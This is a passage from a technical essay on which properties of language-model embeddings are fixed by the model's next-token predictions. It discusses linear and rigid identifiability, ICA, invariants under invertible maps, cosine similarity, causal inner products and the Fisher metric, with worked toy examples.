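This bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so a distortion of 1 percent (L = 0.01) gives a bound of 2.7 times the diameter of the space, which is no constraint. L would have to be about 0.000014 to bring the bound down to a tenth of the diameter. Language models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the constant doesn't shrink as the dimension grows.

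Nelson and colleagues also leave a gap when they apply the theorem to next-token predictors. The theorem requires the two models to have the same outputs, but they use the final embeddings as the outputs, and equal predictions fix those only up to a linear map. If the last layer in the cat-and-dog example passes its input through unchanged, so that L = 0 in both models, the theorem would imply that the intermediate vectors match exactly after a rigid map. But they differ by the map from (a, b) to (a + b, b), which changes distances. Treating the centred token scores as the outputs can repair the argument, since the predictions do fix those. The distance condition must then cover the unembeddings as well as the later layers.

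Whitening the final embeddings is a simpler way to get from linear to rigid maps. Whitening a set of vectors means subtracting their mean and then applying a matrix that makes their coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. If a linear map relates two models' embeddings, a linear map U also relates the whitened versions. Both whitened sets have covariance I, and applying U to vectors with covariance I gives vectors with covariance UUᵀ. Hence UUᵀ = I, so U is a rotation or reflection. Whitening requires only that the embeddings vary in every direction, and does not require hidden sources. However, it makes distances depend on the choice of texts, because embeddings of legal documents and recipes, for example, generally have different covariances.

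ICA can then remove the rotation. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem shows that if a model's representations are identifiable up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they are identifiable up to a signed permutation with error at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ don't depend on ε. The theorem doesn't require the data to come from independent sources, but it does require the ICA algorithm to reach a clear optimum that is unique apart from order and sign. It therefore shows mainly that when ICA already works, small differences between models change its result only slightly.

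The search worked only partly for the two Pythia models. ICA left an error of 20.2 percent of the diameter, about a quarter of the way from the error of the best reordering of coordinates to that of the best rotation with rescaling. Unlike that rotation, ICA was fitted without matched pairs of vectors. For a pair of image models trained to fill in missing patches, its error was 59 percent of the way. Either the language model's vectors have no clear non-Gaussian axes, or the algorithm didn't find the same ones in both copies.

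Nelson and colleagues have better evidence from cell microscopy that ICA axes can be useful. They took an image model's whitened vectors, rotated them either by ICA or at random, and trained a classifier to detect whether a cell had a particular gene disabled. A random rotation loses no information, but the classifier consisted of decision trees, which use one coordinate at a time and so depend on the axes. ICA did better for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

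| Class | What it takes to reach it | What becomes fixed | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Nothing beyond the existence of hidden variables | Which inputs have different vectors | Axes, straight lines, distances |
| Coordinate-wise with permutation | Enough variation across known categories (Zheng and colleagues) | Which coordinate follows which variable | Order, sign and spacing along each axis |
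| Affine | Equal predictions, varied tokens, free output biases | Straight and parallel lines | Origin, axes, lengths, angles |
| Linear | Equal predictions, varied tokens, no biases (Roeder and colleagues) | The origin as well | Axes, lengths, angles |
| Rigid | Equal outputs and later layers that nearly preserve distances (Nelson and colleagues) | Distances and angles, approximately | Origin and axes |
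| Permutation with scaling | Linear mixing of independent sources, at most one Gaussian (Hyvärinen and colleagues); or linear mixing with sparse links (Song and colleagues) | The axes | Order, sign, scale |
| Signed permutation | A linear result, then whitening and ICA with a clear optimum (Nelson and colleagues) | The axes and, by convention, the scale | Order and sign |
| Identity | Named observed variables, one for each source (Hyvärinen and colleagues) | Every coordinate | Nothing in the numbers |

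### Order, sign and name

Stronger assumptions fix the axes but usually not their order or sign, because the same assumptions apply to every hidden variable. If tense and topic are independent and non-Gaussian, they remain so after we swap them, or after we reverse the tense axis so that past is positive and present is negative. The assumptions therefore can't rule out either change.

An assumption can fix order and sign only if it treats the variables differently. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a case from causal modelling. Let x₁ be rainfall and x₂ the level of a river, with x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = bx₁ + e₂, where b is not zero and e₁ and e₂ are independent, non-Gaussian disturbances. Then e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = −bx₁ + x₂, so the matrix that recovers the disturbances has rows (1, 0) and (−b, 1). ICA may return these rows in either order and multiplied by any nonzero constants. But each disturbance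 belongs to one observed variable, so both diagonal entries must be 1. In the wrong order, one of them is 0, which rescaling cannot change. In the right order, dividing each row by its diagonal entry restores the correct scale and sign.

The names in this example come from outside the theorem. We can call e₁ the disturbance to rainfall because someone had already labelled x₁ "rainfall". The coordinates of an embedding have no such labels, and even a theorem that fixed all their values would not provide any.

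Many of the assumptions in the table also can't be confirmed from the data. If two sets of hidden variables could have produced the same data, and an assumption is true of only one of them, no amount of data can show whether the assumption is correct. Data can sometimes refute an assumption, for example when no linear map makes the coordinates independent. If nonlinear maps are allowed, this test can't refute independence, because the percentile construction always finds independent coordinates.

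Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study the effect of dropping such an assumption in models where hidden traits affect many yes-or-no responses, such as answers to exam questions. Researchers usually restrict the distribution of the traits, for instance to a Gaussian, and Cui and Xu note that these restrictions can be hard to verify. Without them, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters, even after we fix the mean and covariance of the traits and ignore rotations. However, under suitable regularity conditions, the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of 1/p as the number of questions p grows. An assumption that we can't verify may therefore matter little in practice, although in this case the rotation remains undetermined.

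Researchers can check which class a method reaches if they already know the hidden variables, which they don't for ordinary text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They found that sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few learned directions, recovered these properties up to roughly a linear map but not up to a signed permutation.

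Assumptions about the model itself are easier to check. We can compute whether the pivot differences span the space and whether the embeddings vary in every direction. We can also run ICA on several trained copies to see whether it finds the same axes. If it does, the axes are statistically identifiable. Claiming that they correspond to hidden variables behind the text is a claim of structural identifiability, which still depends on assumptions about those variables.

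## What survives a linear change of representation

Two models that make the same predictions can have different embeddings, but only by an invertible matrix. So a claim about one model's embeddings holds for every model with the same predictions only if it stays true when we multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix.

### One model in two forms

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", with "the" as the pivot. Its embedding is (1, 0) after "The capital of France is" and (0, 1) after "The capital of Italy is". The pivot differences are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (0, 0) for "the". After the text about France, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. After the text about Italy, "Paris" and "Rome" swap probabilities.

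Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which turns an embedding (a, b) into (a + b, b). To keep the scores the same, we apply M⁻ᵀ to the pivot differences, which turns (c, d) into (c, d − c). This is the same change as in the cat-and-dog example. (M here converts the first model's embeddings into the second's, the opposite direction from the proof.)

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
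| Embedding, French text | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Embedding, Italian text | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Pivot difference, "Paris" | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Pivot difference, "Rome" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Pivot difference, "the" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cosine of the two embeddings | 0 | 0.707 |

Every score is the same in both models. For example, "Paris" after the Italian text scores (0, 1) · (2, 0) = 0 in the first and (1, 1) · (2, −2) = 0 in the second. But the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a common measure of similarity, rises from 0 to 0.707. An invertible matrix can send any two vectors that don't lie on one line to any other two such vectors, so other matrices could give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

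### Why embeddings and probes change in opposite ways

A linear probe reads a property from an embedding by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. In the first model, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives 1 for the French text and 0 for the Italian text. In the second model, the same weights give 1 for both texts, so they no longer distinguish them. The weights (1, −1) recover the original values. In general, a probe w must become M⁻ᵀw, the only vector whose dot product with every Mf(x) equals the original reading w · f(x).

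Suppose a shopkeeper records each basket as *a* apples and *b* pears, then switches to recording the total number of fruits and the number of pears, (*a* + *b*, *b*). If an apple costs *c* and a pear costs *d*, the bill is *ca* + *db*. With the new records, the bill stays the same if the shopkeeper charges *c* for every fruit and adds *d* − *c* for every pear. The prices have to change to undo the change in the quantities. Embeddings behave like quantities, while probes and pivot differences behave like prices. For example, the probe that counts apples is (1, 0) in the old records and (1, −1) in the new ones, where it subtracts the number of pears from the total.

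A steering vector, which we add to an embedding to change the model's output, transforms the same way embeddings do, so adding v in the first model corresponds to adding Mv in the second. A probe's weights transform differently, so using them as a steering vector has different effects in the two models. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0) in the first model. Adding them to the Italian text's embedding gives (1, 1), which makes "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely. The corresponding weights in the second model are (1, −1), and adding them gives (2, 0), which raises "Paris" to 0.965. To get the original effect in the second model, we would instead add M(1, 0), which is (1, 0).

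### The invariants

A third text, "Her favourite city is", has the embedding (1, 1) in the first model and (2, 1) in the second. "Paris" and "Rome" are equally likely after this text. Most surviving properties survive because multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums: M(αu + βv) = αMu + βMv.

- Linear dependence: the city text's embedding is the sum of the other two in both models.
- Parallelism: if the step between two embeddings is β times the step between two others, it is still β times that step after the change.
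- Ratios along a line: the point halfway between the French and Italian texts is (0.5, 0.5) in the first model and (1, 0.5) in the second, which is again halfway.
- Dimension and inclusion of subspaces: embeddings that span a plane still span a plane, and a line inside that plane stays inside it.
- Convexity: a region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The region where "Paris" is the likeliest token is convex in both models.
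- Linear separability: if a probe with a threshold separates two groups of texts in one model, the corresponding probe separates them in the other.
- The pairing of an embedding with a pivot difference: their dot product stays the same, because the two changes cancel.

In a space of d dimensions, an invertible matrix can send any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors. The only invariant relation between the French and Italian embeddings is therefore that they are linearly independent. The embedding of the city text is the sum of those two, and its weights in that sum, 1 and 1, are also invariant.

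If the model has free output biases, the embeddings can also shift. The city text's embedding may then no longer be the sum of the other two, but parallelism, ratios along a line, convexity and linear separability survive.

Roeder and colleagues wanted the representations of two models to be interchangeable in later tasks, and they considered the ability to tell categories apart the most general property to preserve. In the models they study, the boundary between two categories is flat, so a linear map preserves this ability. However, it guarantees only that some separating probe still exists. Some training methods choose the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, which depends on distances that a linear map can change. For the French and Italian texts, the widest-gap boundary is the line where the two coordinates are equal in the first model, and the line where the second coordinate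 is 0.5 in the second model. A text with the embedding (2, 1.5) falls on the French side in the first model, but its counterpart (3.5, 1.5) falls on the Italian side in the second.

### What changes

The same three texts show how a linear change can alter other properties. The first principal component in the table is the direction in which the three embeddings vary most.

| Property | First model | Second model |
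|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, Italian text | 0 | 1 |
| Length of the Italian text's embedding | 1 | 1.41 |
| Angle between the French and Italian texts | 90° | 45° |
| Nearest neighbour of the French text | City text | Italian text |
| Middle text along the first principal component | City text | Italian text |
| Non-zero coordinates, Italian text | 1 | 2 |

The last row concerns sparsity, which means having few non-zero coordinates. Sparsity depends on the basis, as individual coordinates do, while lengths, angles and nearest neighbours depend on the metric. Principal components also depend on the metric, because comparing variation along two directions requires comparing lengths along them.

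Distances between the models' predictions don't have this problem. One such measure is the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two distributions p and q is twice the angle whose cosine is the sum of √(p(y)q(y)) over all tokens y. This distance is about 1.63 between the predictions for the French and Italian texts in both models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same texts. For each model, it ranked the pairs of texts by the distance between the model's predictions, and separately by the distance between its internal vectors. The prediction rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across models, against 0.62 for rankings based on vectors from a middle layer and 0.61 for those from the last layer. Linear changes that left the models' behaviour intact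 steadily lowered the agreement between the vector rankings, but not between the prediction rankings.

The figure of 0.88 shows that the models make similar predictions, but not whether they share an internal geometry. The correlation of 0.61 is more surprising, because models can make equal predictions without any agreement in the ordinary distances between embeddings. Something else about training seems to make those distances similar.

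Nielsen and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity between internal vectors should be unaffected by exactly those transformations that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a direction in each model such that the readings along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It is unaffected by any invertible linear map, so it would rate the two toy models as identical.

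The invariants may not survive if two models' predictions are only nearly equal. We can picture a counterexample from Nielsen and colleagues as a clock face. The unembeddings point to different hours, and each text's embedding points close to the hour of its most likely token. A second model rearranges the tokens around the clock, and each text's embedding moves with its token. If the unembeddings are long enough, both models give the same token nearly all the probability after every text, so the KL divergence between them is tiny. But different tokens are now neighbours, and for some rearrangements no linear map converts one model's embeddings into the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* rules out such cases by requiring a small logit distance.

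### Relational linearity

Marconato and colleagues study a linear pattern that connects the embedding of a text with the embedding of the same text followed by a query. Write s for the text, q for the query and sq for the two together. In the simplest case, a model represents q linearly if one matrix A and one vector a satisfy

f(sq) = A f(s) + a

for every text s. The idea comes from Paccanaro and Hinton, who in 2001 represented things as vectors and relations between them as matrices.

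Suppose that in the first toy model the query "No, the other one:" swaps the two coordinates, so that "Rome" becomes the likeliest token after the French text. The matrix A then turns (a, b) into (b, a). The second model has the same predictions, and its embeddings satisfy

f′(sq) = M f(sq) = M(A f(s) + a) = MAM⁻¹ f′(s) + Ma.

The second model therefore also represents the query linearly, but with the matrix MAM⁻¹, which turns (a, b) into (a, a − b). This matrix maps the French text's (1, 0) to the Italian text's (1, 1), and maps (1, 1) back to (1, 0). The query swaps the coordinates only in the first model, but in both models applying its matrix twice returns the original vector.

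The general definition requires the equation to hold only for the part of the embedding that lies in a chosen subspace Γ. For a yes-or-no question, Γ could be the line along g("yes") − g("no"). Suppose the query is "Is the text written in English?" and the model represents it linearly on this line. Then

log [p("yes" | sq) / p("no" | sq)] = f(s) · Aᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")) + a constant.

A probe with the weights Aᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")) can therefore predict the model's answer from the text's embedding before anyone asks the question, though that answer may be wrong about the text. The definition also covers a query such as "Whatever follows reply with 42", for which A can be zero because the text doesn't affect the answer.

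Steering also has a relational version, in which a vector should change the reply to one query while leaving the replies to certain others alone. Marconato and colleagues claim that such a vector exists if the directions that the target reply depends on don't all lie in the union of the spaces that the other replies depend on. This condition is not sufficient when there are several other queries. If one reply depends on the first coordinate, another on the second and the target on their sum, no vector can change the target reply alone. The condition has to use the span of those spaces instead of their union.

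### When all equivalent models share a linear property

The proof that the second toy model also represents the query linearly relied on the diversity condition, under which one invertible matrix relates the full embeddings. Without that condition, only ℳ and 𝒩, the parts of the embedding space and the pivot-difference space that affect predictions, have to correspond. Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues covers this case. Let Γ_q be the set of vectors Aᵀγ for γ in Γ, which are the directions along which the query reads the original text. If one model represents q linearly on Γ, and

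- Γ lies inside 𝒩, and
- Γ_q lies inside ℳ,

then every model with the same output distribution represents q linearly on the corresponding subspace. Under these conditions, either all the equivalent models have the property or none do. The same holds for the relational kind of probing. If the diversity condition holds, both requirements are automatically true, because ℳ and 𝒩 are the whole space.

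The second requirement fails if the answer to a query depends on a part of the embedding that doesn't affect the next token. In the earlier three-dimensional example, every embedding had the form (a, b, 0) and every pivot difference the form (r, 0, s), so b had no effect on predictions. Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding after the query always equals the value of b before the query. The model then represents the query linearly on the first axis. But an equivalent model can store b³ in place of b, and its first coordinate after the query is then the cube root of the stored number, which no matrix can compute in general.

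### Parallel lines

Researchers have often found that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is nearly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such steps are parallel inside 𝒩 exactly when there is a non-zero number β for which

log [p("easy" | x) / p("easiest" | x)] = β log [p("lucky" | x) / p("luckiest" | x)]

for every context x. Parallelism inside 𝒩 is therefore a fact about the model's probabilities, and their Theorem 15 states that if it holds in one model, it holds in every equivalent one. The definition works equally well for meaningless strings.

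The theorem does not guarantee that parallelism outside 𝒩 is preserved. In the three-dimensional example, where 𝒩 is the first axis, the two pivot differences (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, 10) are parallel in the whole space. An equivalent model could instead have (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3), which are parallel only if we drop the last coordinate.

Exact proportionality is also hard to satisfy. After "You should thank your", the word "lucky" is far more likely than "luckiest", because "stars" probably comes next, while neither "easy" nor "easiest" fits. Real models probably satisfy the equation only roughly, and a linear map does not always preserve near-parallelism. The vectors (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are about 6 degrees apart. If a linear map multiplies the second coordinate by 100, they become (1, 5) and (1, −5), which are about 157 degrees apart.

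Plots along the leading principal components often show parallel lines in the full space, where Theorem 15 doesn't require them. This bears on a puzzle that Marconato and colleagues raise, because one might expect researchers to find a linear property in model after model only if all equivalent models share it. There are two possible explanations. Either the models satisfy the diversity condition, or their architecture or training favours orderly representations. The same two explanations are possible for the lack of large distortions in such plots.

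The diversity condition can't fully explain why plots of trained models so often show nearly parallel lines, because even when it holds, only exact parallelism is invariant. Any model with such a plot has an equivalent model, stretched as in the example above, whose plot doesn't show nearly parallel lines. How the models learn must therefore be part of the explanation.

### The class contains the same information as the distribution

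By Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues, two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they belong to the same equivalence class.

We can construct a member of the class from the probabilities alone. For each text, we take the logarithms of two ratios, the probability of "Paris" to that of "the" and the probability of "Rome" to that of "the". This gives (2, 0) for the French text, (0, 2) for the Italian text and (2, 2) for the city text. These are the first model's embeddings multiplied by 2, and they give the right predictions if the pivot differences for "Paris" and "Rome" become (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, if a model satisfies the diversity condition, the log-ratios of d suitable tokens form the vector Lᵀf(x), where L is the invertible matrix from the proof. Someone who could see only the exact output probabilities of a 768-dimensional model could therefore use the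 log-ratios of 768 such tokens as an embedding.

Every invariant of the embeddings is then a fact about log-ratios. For example, saying that one text's embedding is the sum of two others means that its log-ratios are the sums of theirs, and saying that a model represents a query linearly means that the log-ratios after the query are an affine function of those before it. Marconato and colleagues define paraphrase in terms of log-ratios. For a model, the question "Is the text written in English?" has the same meaning with the answers "yes" and "no" as with the answers "A" and "B" if the log-ratios of the two pairs of answers are proportional for every text. They prove that, under a further condition on the spaces involved, a linear map then relates the relevant parts of the embeddings after the two queries.

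Embeddings are still useful for finding such patterns. Nobody could spot a regularity in a list of next-token probabilities for an unlimited number of texts, while an embedding condenses what matters for the next token into a few hundred or thousand numbers. But a model's predictions already determine every invariant pattern in its embeddings. If the equivalence class were enough to fix what a direction means, the next-token probabilities would be enough as well. A pattern that is not invariant, such as a small angle between two embeddings, depends on something beyond the predictions, for example the architecture or the training run.

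Two networks in the same class are guaranteed to contain the same information only in their final embeddings and unembeddings. They can compute those embeddings in quite different ways, and their earlier layers may contain information that neither the class nor the distribution determines.

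## Interpretability claims that depend on a metric

Many claims about what a language model represents rely on lengths and angles, which can differ between models with the same predictions. Researchers call two concepts similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is high, and independent if the vectors are at right angles. They treat the first principal component as the main direction of variation and claim to have removed a concept after projecting every vector onto the space perpendicular to its direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe that the idea of concepts as directions doesn't require a metric, but the usual evidence for it does.

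These metrics come from a rule for multiplying two vectors, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀQv, where Q is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The length of u is the square root of ⟨u, u⟩, and the cosine is ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the two lengths. All four claims usually assume that Q is the identity matrix, which gives the Euclidean dot product. But if we multiply every embedding by M, we need Q = M⁻ᵀM⁻¹ to keep the same angles. The original and transformed models make the same predictions, so their predictions give us no reason to use the identity in one rather than the other.

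### Similarity as cosine

A well-known warning about cosine came from research on recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a model of a table X that has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the users' embeddings and the rows of B are the items' embeddings. A user's predicted score for an item is the dot product of their embeddings, much as a language model scores a token. One common training objective is to minimise

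‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where the second term discourages the model from fitting noise and λ sets its strength. Both terms contain A and B only through the product ABᵀ. We can therefore multiply any coordinate of the users' embeddings by a non-zero number and divide the same coordinate of the items' embeddings by it, and neither the objective nor the predictions will change.

Rescaling the coordinates does change the cosines. Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every item raises the cosine to 0.6, and halving it lowers the cosine to −0.6. Steck and colleagues show that when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable scalings produced very different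 patterns of similarity among the items.

A second objective penalises the sizes of XA and B separately, so rescaling changes the objective's value. The solution is then unique up to rotation, and its cosines are therefore unique. However, the penalty that makes them unique was chosen for other reasons, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines match similarity of meaning any better.

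*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, not cosine. If training keeps every item's embedding at length 1, rescaling a coordinate would usually change some of those lengths, so the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because they already contain an arbitrary scaling. The argument for fixing the length during training holds for most sets of embeddings, but the proof overlooks exceptions in which changes to different coordinates cancel and leave every length at 1. For example, if all the items lie at (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps every length at 1 but changes the cosine between the two vectors from 0 to 0.5.

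Bouhsine also considers only rescalings of single coordinates, whereas next-token prediction permits any invertible matrix. Fixing the length of every unembedding gives one equation per token, or about 50,000 for GPT-2. A symmetric matrix Q for 768-dimensional vectors has 295,296 free entries, so many matrices other than the identity would satisfy all the equations and give different cosines. Fixing the lengths of the embeddings as well would remove this freedom, because each text adds an equation and the supply of texts is unlimited. Some contrastive models, which learn by matching pairs such as images and captions, normalise both sides.

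Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a hidden layer in each of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate, which left every prediction the same. The cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. Cain reports that about 28 percent of nearest neighbours changed in the first network, but this figure is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list. For lists of ten, an overlap of 0.72 means that they share about eight, so closer to 16 percent changed. The size of these effects depends on the matrix Cain chose.

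With unembeddings, even a shift can change the cosine. In the cat-and-dog example, adding (10, 10) to every unembedding raises the cosine between "cat" and "dog" from 0 to 0.995. Cosine may still work well for a particular model, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple way to check whether it does for a given text encoder.

### Orthogonality and the causal inner product

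In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for a metric that is better justified than the Euclidean one. They saw no obvious reason to expect Euclidean angles to be meaningful, since training fixes the vectors at best up to an invertible matrix.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" for male→female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. English→French and male→female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English→French and English→Russian are not. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

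It would take a very large number of known concepts to find such a product directly. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Every word in the vocabulary counts equally in this draw. In real text the two concepts might be correlated, for instance if French texts were disproportionately about men. The assumption narrows Q down to a family with d free positive numbers, one for each dimension. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among these, and they set them all to 1. The result is

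⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings across the vocabulary.

This product is the same in every equivalent model. If M transforms the embeddings, M⁻ᵀ transforms the differences between unembeddings, and so the new covariance is C′ = M⁻ᵀCM⁻¹. (A shift has no effect, because the covariance subtracts the mean.) Its inverse is MC⁻¹Mᵀ, and therefore

u′ᵀC′⁻¹v′ = (uᵀM⁻¹)(MC⁻¹Mᵀ)(M⁻ᵀv) = uᵀC⁻¹v.

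In the Paris-and-Rome example, the pivot differences for the two cities have a Euclidean cosine of 0 in the first model and −0.71 in the second. With the new product, the cosine is 0.5 in both.

But the cosine would be 0.5 whatever the model had learned about Paris and Rome. When a model that satisfies the diversity condition has only one more token than it has dimensions, this product always places the tokens at the corners of a regular figure, here an equilateral triangle. The 0.5 also depends on weighting the tokens equally. If we weight them by frequency instead, and "the" makes up 80 percent of the text and each city 10 percent, the cosine falls to 0.11. Both numbers are invariant, and the predictions don't determine which weighting to use.

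Park and colleagues tested the product on LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, capitalisation and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions included blocks of related concepts, such as the verb forms. Capitalisation also overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

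Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and its sequel, found similar orthogonality for the opposites joy and sadness, for categories of randomly chosen words, and for untrained unembeddings. The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. The blocks in LLaMA-2 are more informative, because the verb forms would not group together by chance.

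The causal inner product also converts a direction u among the unembeddings into a direction C⁻¹u among the embeddings. Yao and colleagues prove that the only fixed conversion rule compatible with all invertible changes is the one that sends everything to zero. The causal inner product avoids this result because C changes with the model. Park and colleagues added the converted male→female direction to the embeddings of texts such as "Long live the", which made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but hardly affected the choice between "King" and "king". The effect on the log-ratio of two tokens is proportional to the causal inner product between u and the difference of their unembeddings, so the experiment measures the same orthogonality again and is not independent evidence for the metric.

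Park and colleagues also ran a test that needed no metric. They averaged the differences between the unembeddings of French words and their Spanish translations, and used the average as a probe, which separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The test needed no metric because the probe takes the dot product of an embedding with a difference of unembeddings, which is an invariant.

### The Fisher metric

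We can also measure a change to an embedding by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the embedding of x. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

log Z(f + δ) − log Z(f) − δ · ḡ,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 and ḡ is the average unembedding, weighted by the probabilities p(y | x). The first derivative of log Z is ḡ and the second is the covariance of the unembeddings under the same weights. Write H(x) for that covariance. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves approximately

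½ δᵀH(x)δ.

The matrix H(x) defines the Fisher information metric. In an equivalent model, δ becomes Mδ and H(x) becomes M⁻ᵀH(x)M⁻¹, so δᵀH(x)δ stays the same. For a small step δ, the square root of δᵀH(x)δ is approximately the Fisher–Rao distance between the predictions before and after the step. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derive the same metric for a model's final vectors.

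Picozzi extends it to earlier layers by accounting for how a small change there affects the final embedding. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Park and colleagues' causal inner product is a special case of this construction. At the zero embedding, a model without output biases gives every token the same probability, so the covariance H equals C. The causal inner product therefore uses the inverse of the Fisher metric at that point, although hardly any real text would lead to a uniform prediction.

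The angles differ at other points. In the first Paris-and-Rome model, moving along the first axis favours "Paris" and moving along the second favours "Rome". The Fisher angle between the two directions is about 132 degrees after "The capital of France is" and 152 degrees after "Her favourite city is". After the second text, "the" has a probability of only 0.06, so any probability "Paris" gains comes almost entirely from "Rome". Whether two directions are orthogonal can therefore depend on the text. To get a single answer for the whole model, we have to average H(x) over a collection of texts, as Picozzi does with a set of reference prompts.

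Some directions have almost no effect on the prediction, so their length under the Fisher metric is close to zero. Calculations that divide by this length become unstable, so Picozzi adds a small multiple of another matrix, R, to H. The results remain invariant only if R transforms along with the model. Resetting R to the identity in each model makes the results depend on the Euclidean metric again, and the recommended direction changes substantially.

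Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi cites, gives a reason to prefer this metric. Up to an overall scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that is unaffected by transformations that preserve statistical information. But the metric ignores how tokens are related in meaning. If "kitten" and "treaty" are equally likely, moving a little probability from "cat" to either one changes the distribution by the same distance. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes the metric as more semantically meaningful than the Euclidean one. It does reflect what the model does with its vectors, but two texts can be close under it just because the model predicts the same next word for both.

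The KL divergence is also asymmetric, so "halfway between two texts" has two meanings. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares the midpoint of two embeddings with the midpoint of the corresponding average unembeddings. Both midpoints are invariant. The first favours words that are plausible after both texts, and the second gives a mixture of the two predictions. Between the French and Italian texts, the first gives "the" a probability of 0.155, while the second gives 0.107, the same as after each text alone.

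We can therefore derive a metric from the output distribution, but we must first decide which tokens and texts to count, and how heavily to weight them. Researchers could reasonably weight the whole vocabulary equally if they want to know how words differ, and use typical prompts if they want to predict the effects of an intervention.

### The main direction of variation

Principal components also depend on a metric. Whitening the embeddings does not provide a suitable one, because it makes the variance equal in every direction and so leaves no principal direction.

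A metric built from the unembeddings gives corresponding principal directions in equivalent models. It measures a difference v between two embeddings by vᵀCv, where C is the covariance of the unembeddings. This quantity is the variance across the vocabulary of the changes in token scores, so the first principal direction is the one along which the scores vary most. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of ΣC, where Σ is the covariance of the embeddings. In an equivalent model whose embeddings are transformed by M, this product becomes MΣCM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are M times the original ones.

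For the three texts about cities, the main direction is then the contrast between "Paris" and "Rome", which accounts for 90 percent of the variation in both models. In both models, "Her favourite city is" lies in the middle along this direction, whereas ordinary principal components put a different text in the middle for each model. As with any version of the method, the result still depends on the choice of texts.

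Researchers who already know which contrast interests them can avoid the problem by subtracting the average vector of one group of texts from that of another. Yao and colleagues point out that this subtraction requires no metric.

### Removing a concept

Researchers remove a concept from a model's vectors to test whether the model uses it, or to stop a classifier from detecting it. Suppose two formal texts have the embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 1), and two informal ones have (−2, −1) and (0, −1). A probe with the weights (0, 1) can identify formality from the second coordinate alone. Projecting the embeddings onto the space perpendicular to these weights sets the second coordinate to zero. But the first coordinates remain 2 and 0 for the formal texts and −2 and 0 for the informal ones, so a classifier can still do better than chance.

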